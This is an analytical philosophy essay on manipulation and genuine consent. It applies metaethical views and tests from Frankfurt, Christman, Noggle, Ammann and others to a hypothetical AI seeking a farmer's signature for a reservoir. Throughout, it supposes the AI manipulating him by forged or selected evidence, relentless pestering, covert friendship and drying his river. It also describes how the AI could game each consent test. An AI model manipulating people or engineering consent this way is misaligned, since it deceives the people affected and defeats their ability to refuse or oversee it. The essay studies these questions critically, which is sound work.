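Stevenson distinguished two ways of ending a disagreement. Suppose one friend wants to go to the cinema and the other to a concert. The first mentions that the film stars Greta Garbo, whom the second admires, and this new information changes the second friend's preference. But information may not be enough. A sympathetic man and a cold one could agree about every consequence of paying unemployment benefits and still disagree about whether to pay them. The sympathetic man might then describe the lives of the poor so movingly that the cold man begins to care about them. Stevenson called this method persuasive, as opposed to rational.

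Charles Leslie Stevenson's distinction between reasons and persuasion doesn't separate honest influence from manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, his *Ethics and Language* (1944) defines a reason as any factual statement that a speaker thinks likely to change attitudes. A forged survey therefore counts as a reason, just as a true one does, though Stevenson allowed that reasons can be invalid. Persuasion includes both Martin Luther King's repetition of "I have a dream" and flattery. Stevenson didn't look down on persuasion, because he thought people's characters could grow only through such influence.

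### MacIntyre's charge

The Aristotelian philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that emotivism removes any genuine distinction between manipulative and non-manipulative relations. He explained the distinction in Kant's terms. Ana treats Carl as an end if she offers him what she thinks are good reasons and leaves him to judge them, and as a means if she uses whatever will work on him.

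MacIntyre held that offering reasons in this way requires standards that depend on neither Ana's preferences nor Carl's. According to emotivism, no such standards exist for questions of value. On that view, Ana can only express her attitudes and try to change Carl's, choosing her words solely by whether they will work.

MacIntyre had made parts of this case earlier. Mahon, in *MacIntyre and the Emotivists*, quotes MacIntyre's complaint that in Stevenson's examples "everyone is always trying to get at everyone else". MacIntyre also argued that emotivism cannot account for the ordinary meaning of "because". If Ana says that the reservoir is good because it will bring clean water, then on the emotivist view the clean water does not logically support her conclusion. Mentioning it just makes Carl more likely to share her attitude, as a warm smile might.

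MacIntyre thought emotivism was wrong about what moral words mean but largely right about how many people now use them. "That is bad" appeals to a standard that is supposed to apply to everyone, while "I disapprove of this; do so as well" does not. A speaker who has only a preference can therefore give it more authority by stating it in moral words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* describes the resulting "culture of emotivism" as one in which objective-sounding moral language hides arbitrary choices.

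His example was the circle around the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, who believed that goodness was a real property that people could perceive directly. John Maynard Keynes, a member of the circle, recalled that those who spoke with the most conviction won its arguments, and that Moore's gasps of disbelief were very effective. Moore's friends believed in moral facts, so the example suggests that this belief does not stop people from manipulating each other.

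MacIntyre's argument is weakest where people disagree about facts. An emotivist can accept that nobody's attitudes determine whether the water will reach Carl's house or whether the AI forged the survey. Ana can give Carl evidence and let him assess it by the standards he would use for any other survey. MacIntyre could reply that calling evidence "good" is also a value judgement, but Ana and Carl probably share enough standards of evidence to settle a question about water levels. The argument is much harder to answer in the case of the cold man, who knows all the facts and can come to agree only if his attitudes change.

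### Three views that the charge can confuse

People who doubt that there are moral facts can reach quite different views about manipulation, but critics sometimes extend MacIntyre's charge against emotivism to all of them.

Error theorists think that moral judgements are meant to state objective facts and that, since there are no such facts, the judgements are all false. J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, argued that an objective good would be very strange, with "to-be-pursuedness somehow built into it" (quoted in Mahon). An error theorist can accept the ordinary facts that the AI dried up the river on purpose, concealed its aim and ended an objection that Carl would otherwise have kept. But she cannot consistently add that it is true that the AI acted wrongly. She can still dislike what it did and support a rule against it, and Mackie himself thought that people should go on devising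 moral rules to live together.

Expressivism is the modern successor to emotivism, and its leading defenders include Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard. Expressivists can sincerely say that the AI acted wrongly, because they think moral judgements express attitudes or commitments. They deny that a moral fact independent of all such attitudes explains the judgement.

The third view is about reasons, and its best-known defender is Bernard Williams. On this view, Carl has a reason to accept the reservoir only if he could come to accept it by reasoning soundly, without false beliefs, from things he already cares about. This gives a standard for judging Ana's arguments that doesn't depend on what she wants. An accurate survey can show Carl a reason he already has, while a forged one only makes him think he has one.

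But on this view, the AI may have no reason to be honest, since its reasons would depend on its own goals. The view also awkwardly implies that once the river is dry, Carl has a reason to sign if he no longer cares about fishing and could use the money. It therefore leaves open which of his preferences to consult.

### Condemning manipulation without moral facts

Someone who holds any of these views can still distinguish between kinds of influence. Whether an influence worked by changing beliefs, whether those beliefs were true and whether the person influenced noticed it are all factual questions. So MacIntyre's charge must be that subjectivists cannot explain why these differences matter.

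Stevenson considered a munitions maker who calls war good in order to win support for it. Stevenson said he was only describing how the man used the word, and that if readers wanted to condemn the man's influence, he would be willing to join them on another occasion. An emotivist can study persuasion and also disapprove of some of it.

Stevenson gave a similar answer to Richard Brandt, a colleague. Brandt imagined a man who turns against socialised medicine because supporting it would get him thrown out of his favourite club. Because the threat of expulsion changed the man's attitude, emotivism seemed to imply that it was as relevant as any other reason. Stevenson replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that to call a reason irrelevant is to say that it ought not to make a difference. That is a moral judgement, and he had been trying to explain moral argument without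 taking sides in it. So Ana could accept his whole account of how words change attitudes and still refuse to use some words that would work on Carl.

An expressivist can still call manipulation wrong in a case where an AI changes everyone's attitudes so that nobody minds being manipulated. The philosopher Brand Blanshard objected to emotivism with a similar case, in which a rabbit suffers for days in a trap. He thought emotivism implied that the rabbit's pain was not bad until somebody disapproved of it. But emotivism is a theory about what people are doing when they call pain bad, and it leaves open what makes pain bad. Someone can disapprove of all such suffering, including suffering that nobody hears about.

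Blackburn has long argued that an expressivist can call cruelty wrong even in a world where everyone approves of it. The expressivist judges that world by the attitudes she has now, so she can condemn in advance an AI that would make everyone, herself included, content to be manipulated.

A subjectivist who defines the good as what people approve of is in a weaker position. Stevenson discussed a version that defines a good thing as one most people would approve of if they knew its nature and consequences. People could then settle moral questions by counting the approvals of informed voters. An aristocrat would answer that the majority's approval proves nothing, and Stevenson called the definition "democratic propaganda in the guise of a definition". The definition also lets an AI make anything good by changing what informed people approve of. Buchanan's definition of the good has the same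 weakness unless "free" agreement already excludes manipulation.

The English philosopher R. M. Hare thought people could argue rationally about morality even though moral judgements do not describe facts. In a passage quoted by the New World Encyclopedia, he says the emotivists' mistake was their irrationalism. He pointed out that even commands obey rules of logic, and he held that a moral judgement commits the speaker to the same judgement in every similar case. If Ana thinks it is acceptable for the AI to dry up Carl's river to win his consent, she must also think it acceptable for the AI to do something similar to her when she objects. Many people would change their minds at this point. But if Ana sincerely accepts being manipulated herself, Hare cannot show that she is inconsistent.

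Critics can fairly respond that the condemnation then has no authority over her. Suppose Ana knows exactly what the AI will do to Carl and doesn't care. An expressivist can call her mistaken, but can't point to anything beyond attitudes that makes her mistaken. If argument fails, the expressivist can only try to change Ana's attitudes, perhaps by the kind of persuasion that moved the cold man, and the two sides might end up manipulating each other to settle their dispute about manipulation.

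Stevenson accepted that his theory offered no guarantee against this. In his 1944 book, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that people who cherish altruism must fight for it with the words "right" and "wrong", or leave those words to their opponents. He also thought they needed clear reasons, and that appeals to an imaginary moral realm would only discredit them.

Believing in moral facts is of limited help here. Mahon reports William Frankena's distinction between a reason that would move someone to act and a reason that person ought to act on. A moral fact might give Ana a reason of the second kind without having any effect on her. A realist can then say that she is ignoring a fact, which an expressivist cannot say in the same sense. Losing that criticism is serious for people who believe that moral judgements must be held to a standard beyond attitudes. But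 realism gives Carl no extra protection, because an AI indifferent to moral facts would treat him just as badly as one indifferent to other people's disapproval.

### What people want a veto for

A subjectivist can also argue from what Carl already wants. He wants a veto so that nobody can destroy what he cares about without his agreement. If the AI makes him stop caring about the river and then floods the valley, it does what he wanted the veto to prevent, even though it never acts against his current wishes. This argument assumes no moral facts, only that Carl has certain ends and wants the veto to protect them, so error theorists, expressivists and people who base reasons on desires can all accept it.

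It also weakens Buchanan and Tullock's argument that other people's decisions cannot harm someone with a veto. The argument holds only if he will still veto what he now considers harmful. By his present standards, Carl would lose 4 from an uncompensated reservoir. If the AI has an even chance of making him indifferent before the vote, his expected loss under the unanimity rule is 2. If the AI is certain to succeed, his loss is 4, the same as if Ana and Ben could outvote him.

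This argument separates honest from dishonest information better than Stevenson's distinction does. A true survey helps Carl use his veto to protect what he cares about, whereas a forged one may lead him to give up something he would have kept had he known the truth. The argument is weaker against selective evidence, because the voter in the one-voter persuasion model lost nothing on average by relying on the sender's test.

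The main difficulty is that people sometimes benefit from changes they would have resisted. Suppose Ben dislikes newcomers to the valley, vetoes every plan to house them and would refuse any attempt to change his mind. To win his vote, the AI arranges for him to work alongside some of them for a year. He becomes fond of them, feels ashamed of his old attitude and supports the houses. The argument from the purpose of the veto implies that the AI has defeated Ben's veto just as it defeated Carl's. Ben's later gratitude doesn't settle whether the AI manipulated him, because a skilful manipulator could leave him grateful too.

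Perhaps the veto should protect only a person's deeper values. Allan (2015), in *A Defence of Emotivism*, distinguishes passing wants from values, which he takes to be a person's most lasting and reflective attitudes, including ideals about what sort of person to be. He borrows Stevenson's example of a conscript who finds he is afraid of being killed and suppresses the fear out of shame. He also thinks a man who discovers he has always looked down on other races may decide to suppress that attitude. If Ben already believed in treating people fairly, his year with the newcomers may have brought his feelings into line with his ideals.

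This doesn't help if Ben has thought hard about his hostility and regards it as one of his ideals. Somebody also has to decide which attitudes are deep. If an AI seeking consent made that decision, it would have an incentive to classify Carl's love of the river as a passing want and Ben's belief in fairness as a value, whether or not that was accurate.

Another rule would let the AI educate people but not benefit from the result. Ben could spend his year with the newcomers, but his original objection would still block the houses the AI wanted to build. The newcomers would then go without homes because of an objection that nobody, including Ben, still held. Most people would probably accept such a delay if it protected a man's love of a river, but resent it if it protected a prejudice. The purpose of the veto cannot justify treating the two men differently, because both wanted to protect ends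 they had at the time. A subjectivist who wants to make an exception for Ben has to appeal to her own attitude to prejudice, which Ben could have rejected before his year with the newcomers.

The argument also gives Ana no direct reason to respect the purpose of Carl's veto, since she would gain from defeating it. She may have an indirect reason if she needs him to accept the unanimity rule. If Carl can foresee what the AI might do to his preferences, he will want a ban on manipulation before he agrees, and they will have to decide what the ban covers.

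### Who decides what counts as manipulation

An AI or its designers can also influence people by how they define manipulation. *Facts and Values* (Stevenson, 1963) reprints Stevenson's 1938 essay on "persuasive definitions", which give a familiar word a new meaning while keeping the feelings attached to it. In his main example, people admire "culture", by which they mean wide reading and knowledge of the arts. A speaker who cares more about imagination says that true culture is imaginative sensitivity. If his listeners accept the definition, they will admire imagination more and reading less. They may not notice the influence, because the word was already vague.

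Stevenson also quotes a scene from Aldous Huxley's novel *Eyeless in Gaza* in which one character says that people must become prisoners to have "true freedom". Another replies that calling imprisonment true freedom will attract people to the prison. "Consent" can be redefined in the same way. Designers could say that Carl's true consent is what he gives once he has stopped being sentimental about the river, and people who value consent might accept this.

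Requiring everyone to agree on the definition would not be enough to prevent this, because the AI could manufacture that agreement too. To rule that out, people would need a standard for judging whether the agreement was genuine, another for judging how they came to adopt that standard, and so on without end.

Applying a definition of manipulation to its own adoption stops the regress, but conflicting definitions may each pass their own test. Suppose a strict definition counts as manipulation any deliberate change to what people care about that is made to win their consent, while a loose one counts only lies. Before the river dried up, Carl wanted the strict definition. Now that he is content, he prefers the loose one. Under the strict definition, his earlier view counts, so he genuinely consents to the strict definition. Under the loose one, his present view counts because nobody lied to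 him, so he genuinely consents to the loose definition.

Baum reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that follow the combined values of a society. Designers cannot consult the combined values to decide whose values count or how to measure and combine them, because those decisions determine what the combined values are. Baum argues that designers also cannot derive a standard for good and bad manipulation from the combined values, because the standard affects those values.

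That inference seems slightly too strong. If people would choose the strict definition whichever definition was used to identify their genuine values, designers could adopt it without circular reasoning. This may be true in some extreme cases, since few people would choose a definition that allowed an AI to kill objectors. But Carl's case shows that a person can support either of two definitions, depending on which one is used to identify his values. Designers then cannot use his values to choose between them, and Baum's conclusion holds.

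Baum suggests three ways to judge whether a manipulation is good or bad. One is to ask whether an existing social choice process, such as a democratic legislature, supports or forbids it. By this test, killing people to change a society's values would be bad wherever democratic laws forbid murder. The test gives no protection in a country whose laws do not come from such a process, and it depends on the process itself not having been manipulated.

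Another test is whether the act improves the way society counts people's values. On this test, the campaign for women's suffrage was a good manipulation, because it included people whom the vote had wrongly excluded. But if only living people count, killing someone does not make the count less accurate, so the test does not rule it out. For such cases, Baum turns to ethical theories that do not depend on combining people's values. He thinks the need for them is a reason for AI ethics not to rely on social choice alone.

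An AI could, for example, aim mainly at people's happiness and follow their combined values only where doing so would not greatly reduce that happiness. This would rule out some terrible acts even if everyone had come to approve of them, but it might still allow the AI to make Carl contentedly indifferent to his river. Baum adds that someone could manipulate this standard too, by changing how much happiness people can feel.

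A subjectivist can support such a standard as an expression of what she cares about, but building it into an AI imposes it on people who disagree. Baum accepts that designers cannot avoid imposing something. Requiring unanimous agreement to adopt the standard would also be an imposition, since some people would prefer a majority vote or the judgement of experts. Even if moral facts supplied a correct definition of manipulation, people would still have to find it and agree to use it, and an AI could interfere with both.

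The regress matters less in practice if people adopt a definition before the AI can influence them, because the AI would not then have produced the agreement that was supposed to restrain it. The definition might still be a poor one, and earlier generations, advertisers and politicians would have helped to shape the attitudes behind it. Stevenson thought that communities come to share moral attitudes largely because their members influence one another in this way.

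People would still want to correct the definition as they discovered new kinds of influence. If nobody can amend it, the AI may use methods that its writers did not foresee. If amending it requires unanimous consent, the AI can protect those methods by persuading one person to vote against the change.

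## Tests of genuine consent and how manipulation could pass them

People who want to settle what counts as manipulation before an AI can influence them need a definition. Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell a person's own wants from those planted by someone else, and most rely mainly on the person's own attitudes. Most of these philosophers were writing about free will, well-being or autonomy (a person's capacity to govern his own life) rather than votes, so some of their tests must be extended before they apply to consent. They also had human manipulators in mind, who cannot search through thousands of methods for one that passes a given test.

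### Four ways to win one signature

Suppose Ana offers Carl 5 to accept the reservoir. He estimates that he would lose 4 if his fields stayed dry and 7 if they flooded in wet years. He expects floods, so he refuses. The AI then gets his signature in one of four ways.

The complete evidence shows that Carl's fear is mistaken. The AI shows him the whole survey, he checks it, and he signs because he now expects to gain 1.

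In the other three versions the fields really will flood, so signing leaves Carl 2 worse off. In the selected-evidence version, the AI shows him accurate measurements from dry years and leaves out the wet ones. In the repetition version, he knows about the floods, but the AI brings up the reservoir several times a day for a year, until he signs to make it stop. In the friendship version, he also knows about the floods. The AI keeps him company for a year, helps with his accounts and listens to stories about his parents. It never lies, but it doesn't tell him that it befriended him to get his signature. By the time it mentions how much it hopes for the reservoir, he wants to please it, so he signs.

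### Asking him afterwards

The simplest test is whether Carl is later glad of the change. The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin described a version of it in a 1972 essay on paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. He suggested that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will eventually see the point. He called what they rely on "future-oriented consent", which requires that the person comes to welcome the interference. The test works well for a child whose parents made her learn to read.

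As in Ben's case, though, gratitude doesn't show that the method was honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers for her. She may be grateful for the rest of her life, but he still manipulated her.

Carl will be glad he signed if he saw the complete evidence. If he saw selected evidence, he will be glad until the first flood. If he signed after a year of pestering, he will probably be resentful, though he may get used to the reservoir, as people get used to losses in von Weizsäcker's model. If the AI befriended him, he may stay glad as long as the friendship lasts.

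An AI could therefore pass the test by continuing whatever made Carl content. It could also choose when and how to ask him. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate rather than its death rate, although both figures gave the same information. They conclude that asking people what they prefer can change what they prefer.

The test has another problem when it is part of a voting rule. The AI needs a verdict before it builds anything, so it would have to predict whether Carl will be grateful. The better it is at changing people, the more reliably it can predict that they will be grateful.

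### Wanting to be moved by the desire

In a 1971 paper on free will, Harry Frankfurt drew attention to people's desires about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to act on the craving. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for a desire about which desire should lead to action. On his account, people exercise freedom of the will by making sure they act on the desires they want to act on. Under a consent test based on this account, Carl's signature counts if he wants to act on the desire that made him sign.

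The test correctly rejects consent won by repetition. Carl signs because he longs for quiet, but he wants his judgement about the farm to decide the matter, so he is like the unwilling addict. The test wrongly accepts consent won by selected evidence. Carl wants concern for his fields to decide, and it does, but he is wrong about what will happen to them. Consent won through friendship also passes if he is proud of doing things for his friends.

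An AI could pass the test by changing both Carl's desires and what he thinks of them. A year of praise for his generosity might do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) reports the objection that manipulation can taint a person's judgements about his desires just as easily as the desires themselves. Checking those judgements against a third level of desires raises the same problem at that level, and so on without end.

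Frankfurt later required a person to identify with a desire wholeheartedly, which stops the regress but gives no protection against an AI that can make people wholehearted. In 1971 he had remarked that someone may feel unfree on realising that his will matched his second-order volitions by luck and not through his own doing. That might count against a match arranged by an AI. But he later argued that how a person came to identify with a desire makes no difference.

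### What he would want if he knew everything

Detecting manipulation through selected evidence requires a test based on information. Richard Brandt, the colleague who had challenged Stevenson's emotivism, proposed one in 1979. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", meaning repeated and vivid exposure to all the available relevant facts. In 1986 Peter Railton similarly defined a person's good as what he would want his actual self to want if he knew everything about himself and his situation and reasoned without error. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear liquids.

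Under this kind of test, Carl's signature counts as genuine consent if a fully informed Carl would want him to sign. A signature obtained by showing him selected evidence fails, because the missing figures show that signing leaves him worse off by 2.

Repetition is a harder case. In Railton's version, the informed Carl advises a man whom an AI pesters every day. If another year of pestering would leave him worse off by 3 and signing would leave him worse off by only 2, then signing is good advice. An AI could therefore pass the test by making refusal unpleasant enough. To prevent this, designers would have to ask what the informed Carl would want if the AI were going to leave the man alone whether or not he signed, which brings back the question of the baseline.

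Information can also change a desire without correcting a mistake. A person who vividly imagined how digestion works might lose his appetite for dinner with friends, but that would hardly show that he had been wrong to want the dinner. And a desire can survive any amount of information because someone implanted it firmly.

Nobody can interview the informed Carl, so the AI has to estimate what he would say. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that observers cannot work out both what someone wants and how rational he is from his behaviour alone, without first making some normative assumptions. Carl's refusals fit a sensible man who dislikes the reservoir as well as they fit a confused man who would welcome it if he could think straight. An AI that needed his consent would have reason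 to favour the second explanation.

Another difficulty, which Franklin and his co-authors raise, is that theorists usually imagine the ideal chooser as calm, informed and unhurried, but some people feel that their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of life. Whoever chooses the ideal conditions has therefore already decided whether to trust Carl's calm preferences or his emotional ones.

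### Accepting how the desire arose

The philosopher John Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, makes a person's history part of the test. He imagines a woman who is devoted to revolutionary activities only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, and she has suppressed the memory. He thinks her autonomy is in doubt if she would disavow her devotion on learning its cause.

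On Christman's account, a person is generally autonomous with respect to a trait if she would not feel deeply alienated from it when reflecting on how it developed. Alienation means wanting to reject the trait and resist its effects. The reflection must also be free of factors that guarantee its result, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that left her little chance to question anything. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes a later version in which Christman adds that the person must be competent to act on the trait and able to reflect on it critically.

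Christman's test is about values and commitments, but it extends easily to Carl's signature. Carl would withdraw it if he discovered the missing pages, and he already resents the pestering. The friendship is harder to judge because the test depends on how he feels about it in light of its history, and he may disapprove only of the history. Christman gives the example of someone who thinks his upbringing was too strict but accepts the way he turned out. Carl could likewise be angry about how the AI set out to befriend him and still not want to lose his friend. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Politics of Persons*, Christman does not require that people be psychologically able to revise their commitments, so the friendship could pass even if Carl could not give it up.

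Alfred Mele published a harder case in 1995. Ann is a philosopher who works tirelessly because she values the work above almost everything. Beth is equally talented, but she has other interests and publishes less. Their dean wants more output, so he hires brainwashers who secretly give Beth the same values as Ann. Beth now works just as hard, and when she reflects on her new values, she endorses them as fully as Ann endorses hers. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth isn't, even though they are now psychologically alike.

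Beth passes Frankfurt's test. She may also pass Christman's, since she could learn what the dean did and be grateful to him. Christman could answer that the implanted values distort her reflection by guaranteeing its result. But then the same might be true of anyone whose parents raised her to love hard work. Mele explains that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life, left her practically unable to shed the new values, and did so without her having arranged it.

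An AI could avoid resembling the dean by working slowly and through conversation, so that Carl thought about each step himself. Quante objects that Christman rules out only deep alienation, and that many milder conflicts lie between this and full endorsement. So the AI would not need Carl to accept the friendship fully, as long as his unease stayed below the point at which he would repudiate it.

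### Hidden influence, bad reasons and carelessness

Other philosophers look at the influence rather than at the person's attitude to it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. In another article from that year, they explain that only the covertness is strictly necessary. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it, and manipulators usually achieve this by exploiting a weakness.

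They illustrate the condition with two groups of friends. One group puts fine martinis in front of someone who loves them but ought not to drink. The other group knows he worries about his weight and posts articles about calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. They think only the second group manipulates him, although it leads him to the better decision, because he can see what the first group is doing and take it into account.

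This test catches selected evidence, because Carl doesn't know that the AI chose the pages. It also catches the AI befriending Carl, because he doesn't know why it is being kind. But repetition passes, because Carl can see it happening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation treats nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as counterexamples for the same reason. Susser and his co-authors would reply that if Carl could not resist, the AI coerced him, and if he could, he gave in to a bad reason. They may be right about what "manipulation" means, but a unanimity rule would then need a separate test for pressure.

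An AI could pass the covertness test by disclosing its aim but not its methods. It might tell Carl on the first day that it works for Ana and would like him to agree. He would then know that it was trying to influence him, but not which of its habits were doing so. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has asked whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain why they work psychologically. The three authors think not, because an ordinary smoker can guess roughly why the pictures are there. Carl may be unable to make even a rough guess about what an AI companion is doing.

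Its designers could add that some hidden influence is unavoidable, because any conversation affects people in ways they don't notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the case of a man on a crowded train. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a job rival off the train as the doors close.

Robert Noggle proposed a rival definition of manipulation in 1996. He argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. For example, a belief should be true and an emotion should suit the situation. Under his definition, a person manipulates someone by trying to make that person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals. Shakespeare's Iago fits the definition because he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. Manipulation doesn't have to be secret, so openly trying to make someone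 feel guilty for no good reason would count.

Charm and nagging are also problems for this account, because they need not involve any trick. In 2025 Noggle extended it to cover pressure, which he thinks works by getting people to act against their own better judgement. The extended account may still not cover Carl, who is pestered into signing. If signing makes him worse off by 2 and another year of pestering would make him worse off by 3, he makes no mistake by signing.

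In the 1996 version, the ideals that count are the manipulator's own. An AI that sincerely regarded Carl's affection as appropriate, and his signature as a fitting expression of it, would not count as manipulating him. Designers could therefore pass the test by building an AI that believed what it told people. Other philosophers use objective ideals, which removes this loophole but requires someone to say which emotions are actually appropriate.

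Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account the most influential one but objects to it. Klenk thinks a manipulator is careless, meaning he doesn't care whether his method shows the other person any reason to do what he wants. This fits an AI trained only to collect signatures. It doesn't need to deceive Carl, and it shows him accurate surveys or keeps him company depending on which works. On Klenk's account, even showing Carl the complete evidence could be manipulative. That seems too harsh on Carl, who checked the evidence and got what he wanted. It may be a fair criticism of the AI, but the rule has to test whether Carl's consent is good.

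### Keeping control of the change

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, proposes judging changes in people's values by how they come about, whatever the new values are. She compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommender system starts showing a stream of videos about it.

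Ammann calls a preference change legitimate to the degree that the person determines the process and remains able to slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't. Finley's falls in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the company's interests shaped which videos appeared, and Finley may have found it hard to stop. Ammann presents the criterion as a starting point and doesn't expect it to settle every case.

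Repetition fails the test because Carl could stop the AI only by signing. Selected evidence fails too, because he could not correct for pages he didn't know were missing. Friendship resembles Finley's case. Carl could have sent the AI away on any day of the year, but each day made him less likely to want to. An AI could easily pass the test by giving him a stop button if it could predict that he would not press it.

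The criterion can also be too strict. A reader of Ammann's proposal suggested that some changes are like crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous, and that a person might endorse such a change both before and after. Ammann accepts that the criterion would forbid some good changes, such as making everyone peaceful at the press of a button. She keeps it because she fears that abandoning it would lead to much worse outcomes. But she also thinks that preventing legitimate changes does harm, so forbidding all influence would not be safe.

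### Agreeing to the method in advance

The remaining test is whether Carl agreed to the kind of influence before it began. Dworkin's essay on paternalism contains the classic case. Odysseus knows what the Sirens' song will do to him, so he orders his men to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. When he begs them to untie him, they are right to refuse, because this is the change of mind he wanted to guard against. The test works equally well for someone who asks a therapist to help her lose her fear of flying.

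Franklin and colleagues develop the idea for AI systems by distinguishing meta-preferences, which are about what one's preferences should be, from preference-change preferences, which are about how they should form. Someone might be happy to end up liking jazz but still object to being made to like it through subliminal messages. The researchers think both kinds belong in any account of when an AI may change people, although a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

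Suppose Carl says beforehand that he will look at evidence but doesn't want to be pestered. Showing him all the evidence passes the test, while repeating the same argument fails. Showing him only selected evidence also passes unless he thought to ask for all of it, because he agreed to "evidence". He didn't mention friendship because it didn't occur to him that an AI might use it to persuade him. Whether friendship passes depends on whether the rule forbids every method he didn't mention or allows every method he didn't exclude.

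An AI could exploit this by asking Carl for permission in general terms, such as to "talk things over", or by asking to use a method that is stronger than he realises. It could also influence his preferences about influence before anyone recorded them. If the record could be updated, a year of pleasant company might make him want more of it.

The test sometimes rules out things that would benefit people. A member of a cult may have asked never to hear criticism of it, so even complete and accurate evidence against it would fail the test. Friendships would also fail if they needed advance permission, since hardly anyone asks for it.

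Franklin and colleagues avoid some of these results by recommending particular preferences. They argue that people have strong reason to prefer methods that are not manipulative, are meant to serve their best interests and help them reach their goals. But this changes the test from what people do prefer to what they ought to prefer. The cult member's preference differs from the recommended ones, so someone would have to decide that it doesn't count.

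### The verdicts compared

The table applies each test to the four versions. "Passes" means that the test would treat Carl's consent as genuine.

| Test | Complete evidence | Selected evidence | Repetition | Friendship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later endorsement (Dworkin) | Passes | Passes until a flood | Fails, unless he adapts | Passes |
| Higher-order desires (Frankfurt) | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
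| Full information (Brandt, Railton) | Passes | Fails | Fails, unless refusal means more pestering | Unclear |
| Acceptance of origin (Christman) | Passes | Fails | Fails | Unclear |
| No hidden influence (Susser and others) | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| No faulty reasons (Noggle, 1996) | Passes | Fails | Probably passes | Unclear |
| Control of the change (Ammann) | Passes | Fails | Fails | Unclear |
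| Prior consent to the method | Passes | Passes, unless he asked for everything | Fails | Fails, unless silence counts as permission |

Only the complete-evidence version passes every test, but each of the others passes at least one. The friendship version has the most mixed results, perhaps because people are unsure what to think of it. Friends often do each other big favours, and nobody regards them as invalid. The problem here seems to be that the AI formed the friendship in order to ask for the favour, and most of the tests detect that only if Carl himself would mind.

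### Whether a combination does better

Requiring consent to pass several tests helps only if the tests fail for different reasons. Suppose a manipulator has an even chance of passing each of three tests. If the chances are independent, it passes all three one time in eight. But later endorsement, Frankfurt's test and Christman's all depend on Carl's attitudes after he has been influenced. An AI that makes him thoroughly content with his new friend will probably pass all three, so its overall chance could stay close to one in two.

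Prior consent, full information and the absence of hidden influence are a better set of tests, because the first depends on what Carl said beforehand, the second on what is true about the reservoir, and the third on how the AI behaved. Each doubtful version fails at least one of them, provided that prior consent covers only the methods Carl named and that the informed Carl judges the deal as if the pestering would stop. Giving Carl complete evidence passes all three.

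Kanwal and Tran's proposed combination of conditions would catch the missing pages because it includes grounding in evidence. But it also includes protection from manipulation, which requires one of the definitions above.

Only the prior-consent test uses a standard set by Carl's own attitudes before the influence begins. The full-information test could do the same if designers applied it to the desires he had before he met the AI. Friendship would then fail the test, because by those desires he loses 2 and gets nothing he wanted in return. The standard for hidden influence can also be set beforehand, but by other people, because Carl doesn't decide what counts as a weakness in his judgement.

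Several of the tests depend on a judgement about what is good for Carl, though their wording doesn't make this obvious. Saying that an AI exploited his loneliness assumes that the loneliness is a weakness rather than a good reason to want company. Noggle's ideals require a view about which emotions are appropriate, and the philosopher Anne Barnhill, who holds a similar theory, explicitly refers to the person's self-interest. Brandt and Railton need to say how vividly the informed Carl should picture each fact. Christman must decide which kinds of upbringing distort reflection.

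Later endorsement and Frankfurt's test rely least on such judgements, but they are the easiest for an AI to pass because they depend entirely on attitudes it may have produced. Prior consent avoids both problems, but it would also protect Ben's hostility to newcomers, because he would have refused the year that ended it.

A capable AI might still pass the stronger combination of tests. Suppose it tells Carl on the first day that it hopes to become his friend, that friends often want to please each other, and that it would like him to sign one day. He laughs and agrees to the experiment. A year later he signs, knowing that he will lose 2 by doing so. The AI has hidden nothing, he agreed to the method, and a fully informed Carl might well think the favour worth doing. Susser and his co-authors would probably not call this manipulation. Klenk could, if the AI chose friendship only because it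 worked. Carl's consent seems as good as most people's if he understood how strongly a year of such company would affect him, but it is worth much less if he agreed because he thought it could never work on him. The tests don't distinguish between these cases unless someone measures how persuasive the AI is and tells him.

Adding conditions can also weaken a rule if all of them must be met before it applies. The draft of the European Union's AI Act that Franklin and colleagues quote banned subliminal techniques that distort behaviour, but only where they cause physical or psychological harm. The ban arguably would not have covered an AI that used such techniques to get Carl's signature without harming him in either way.

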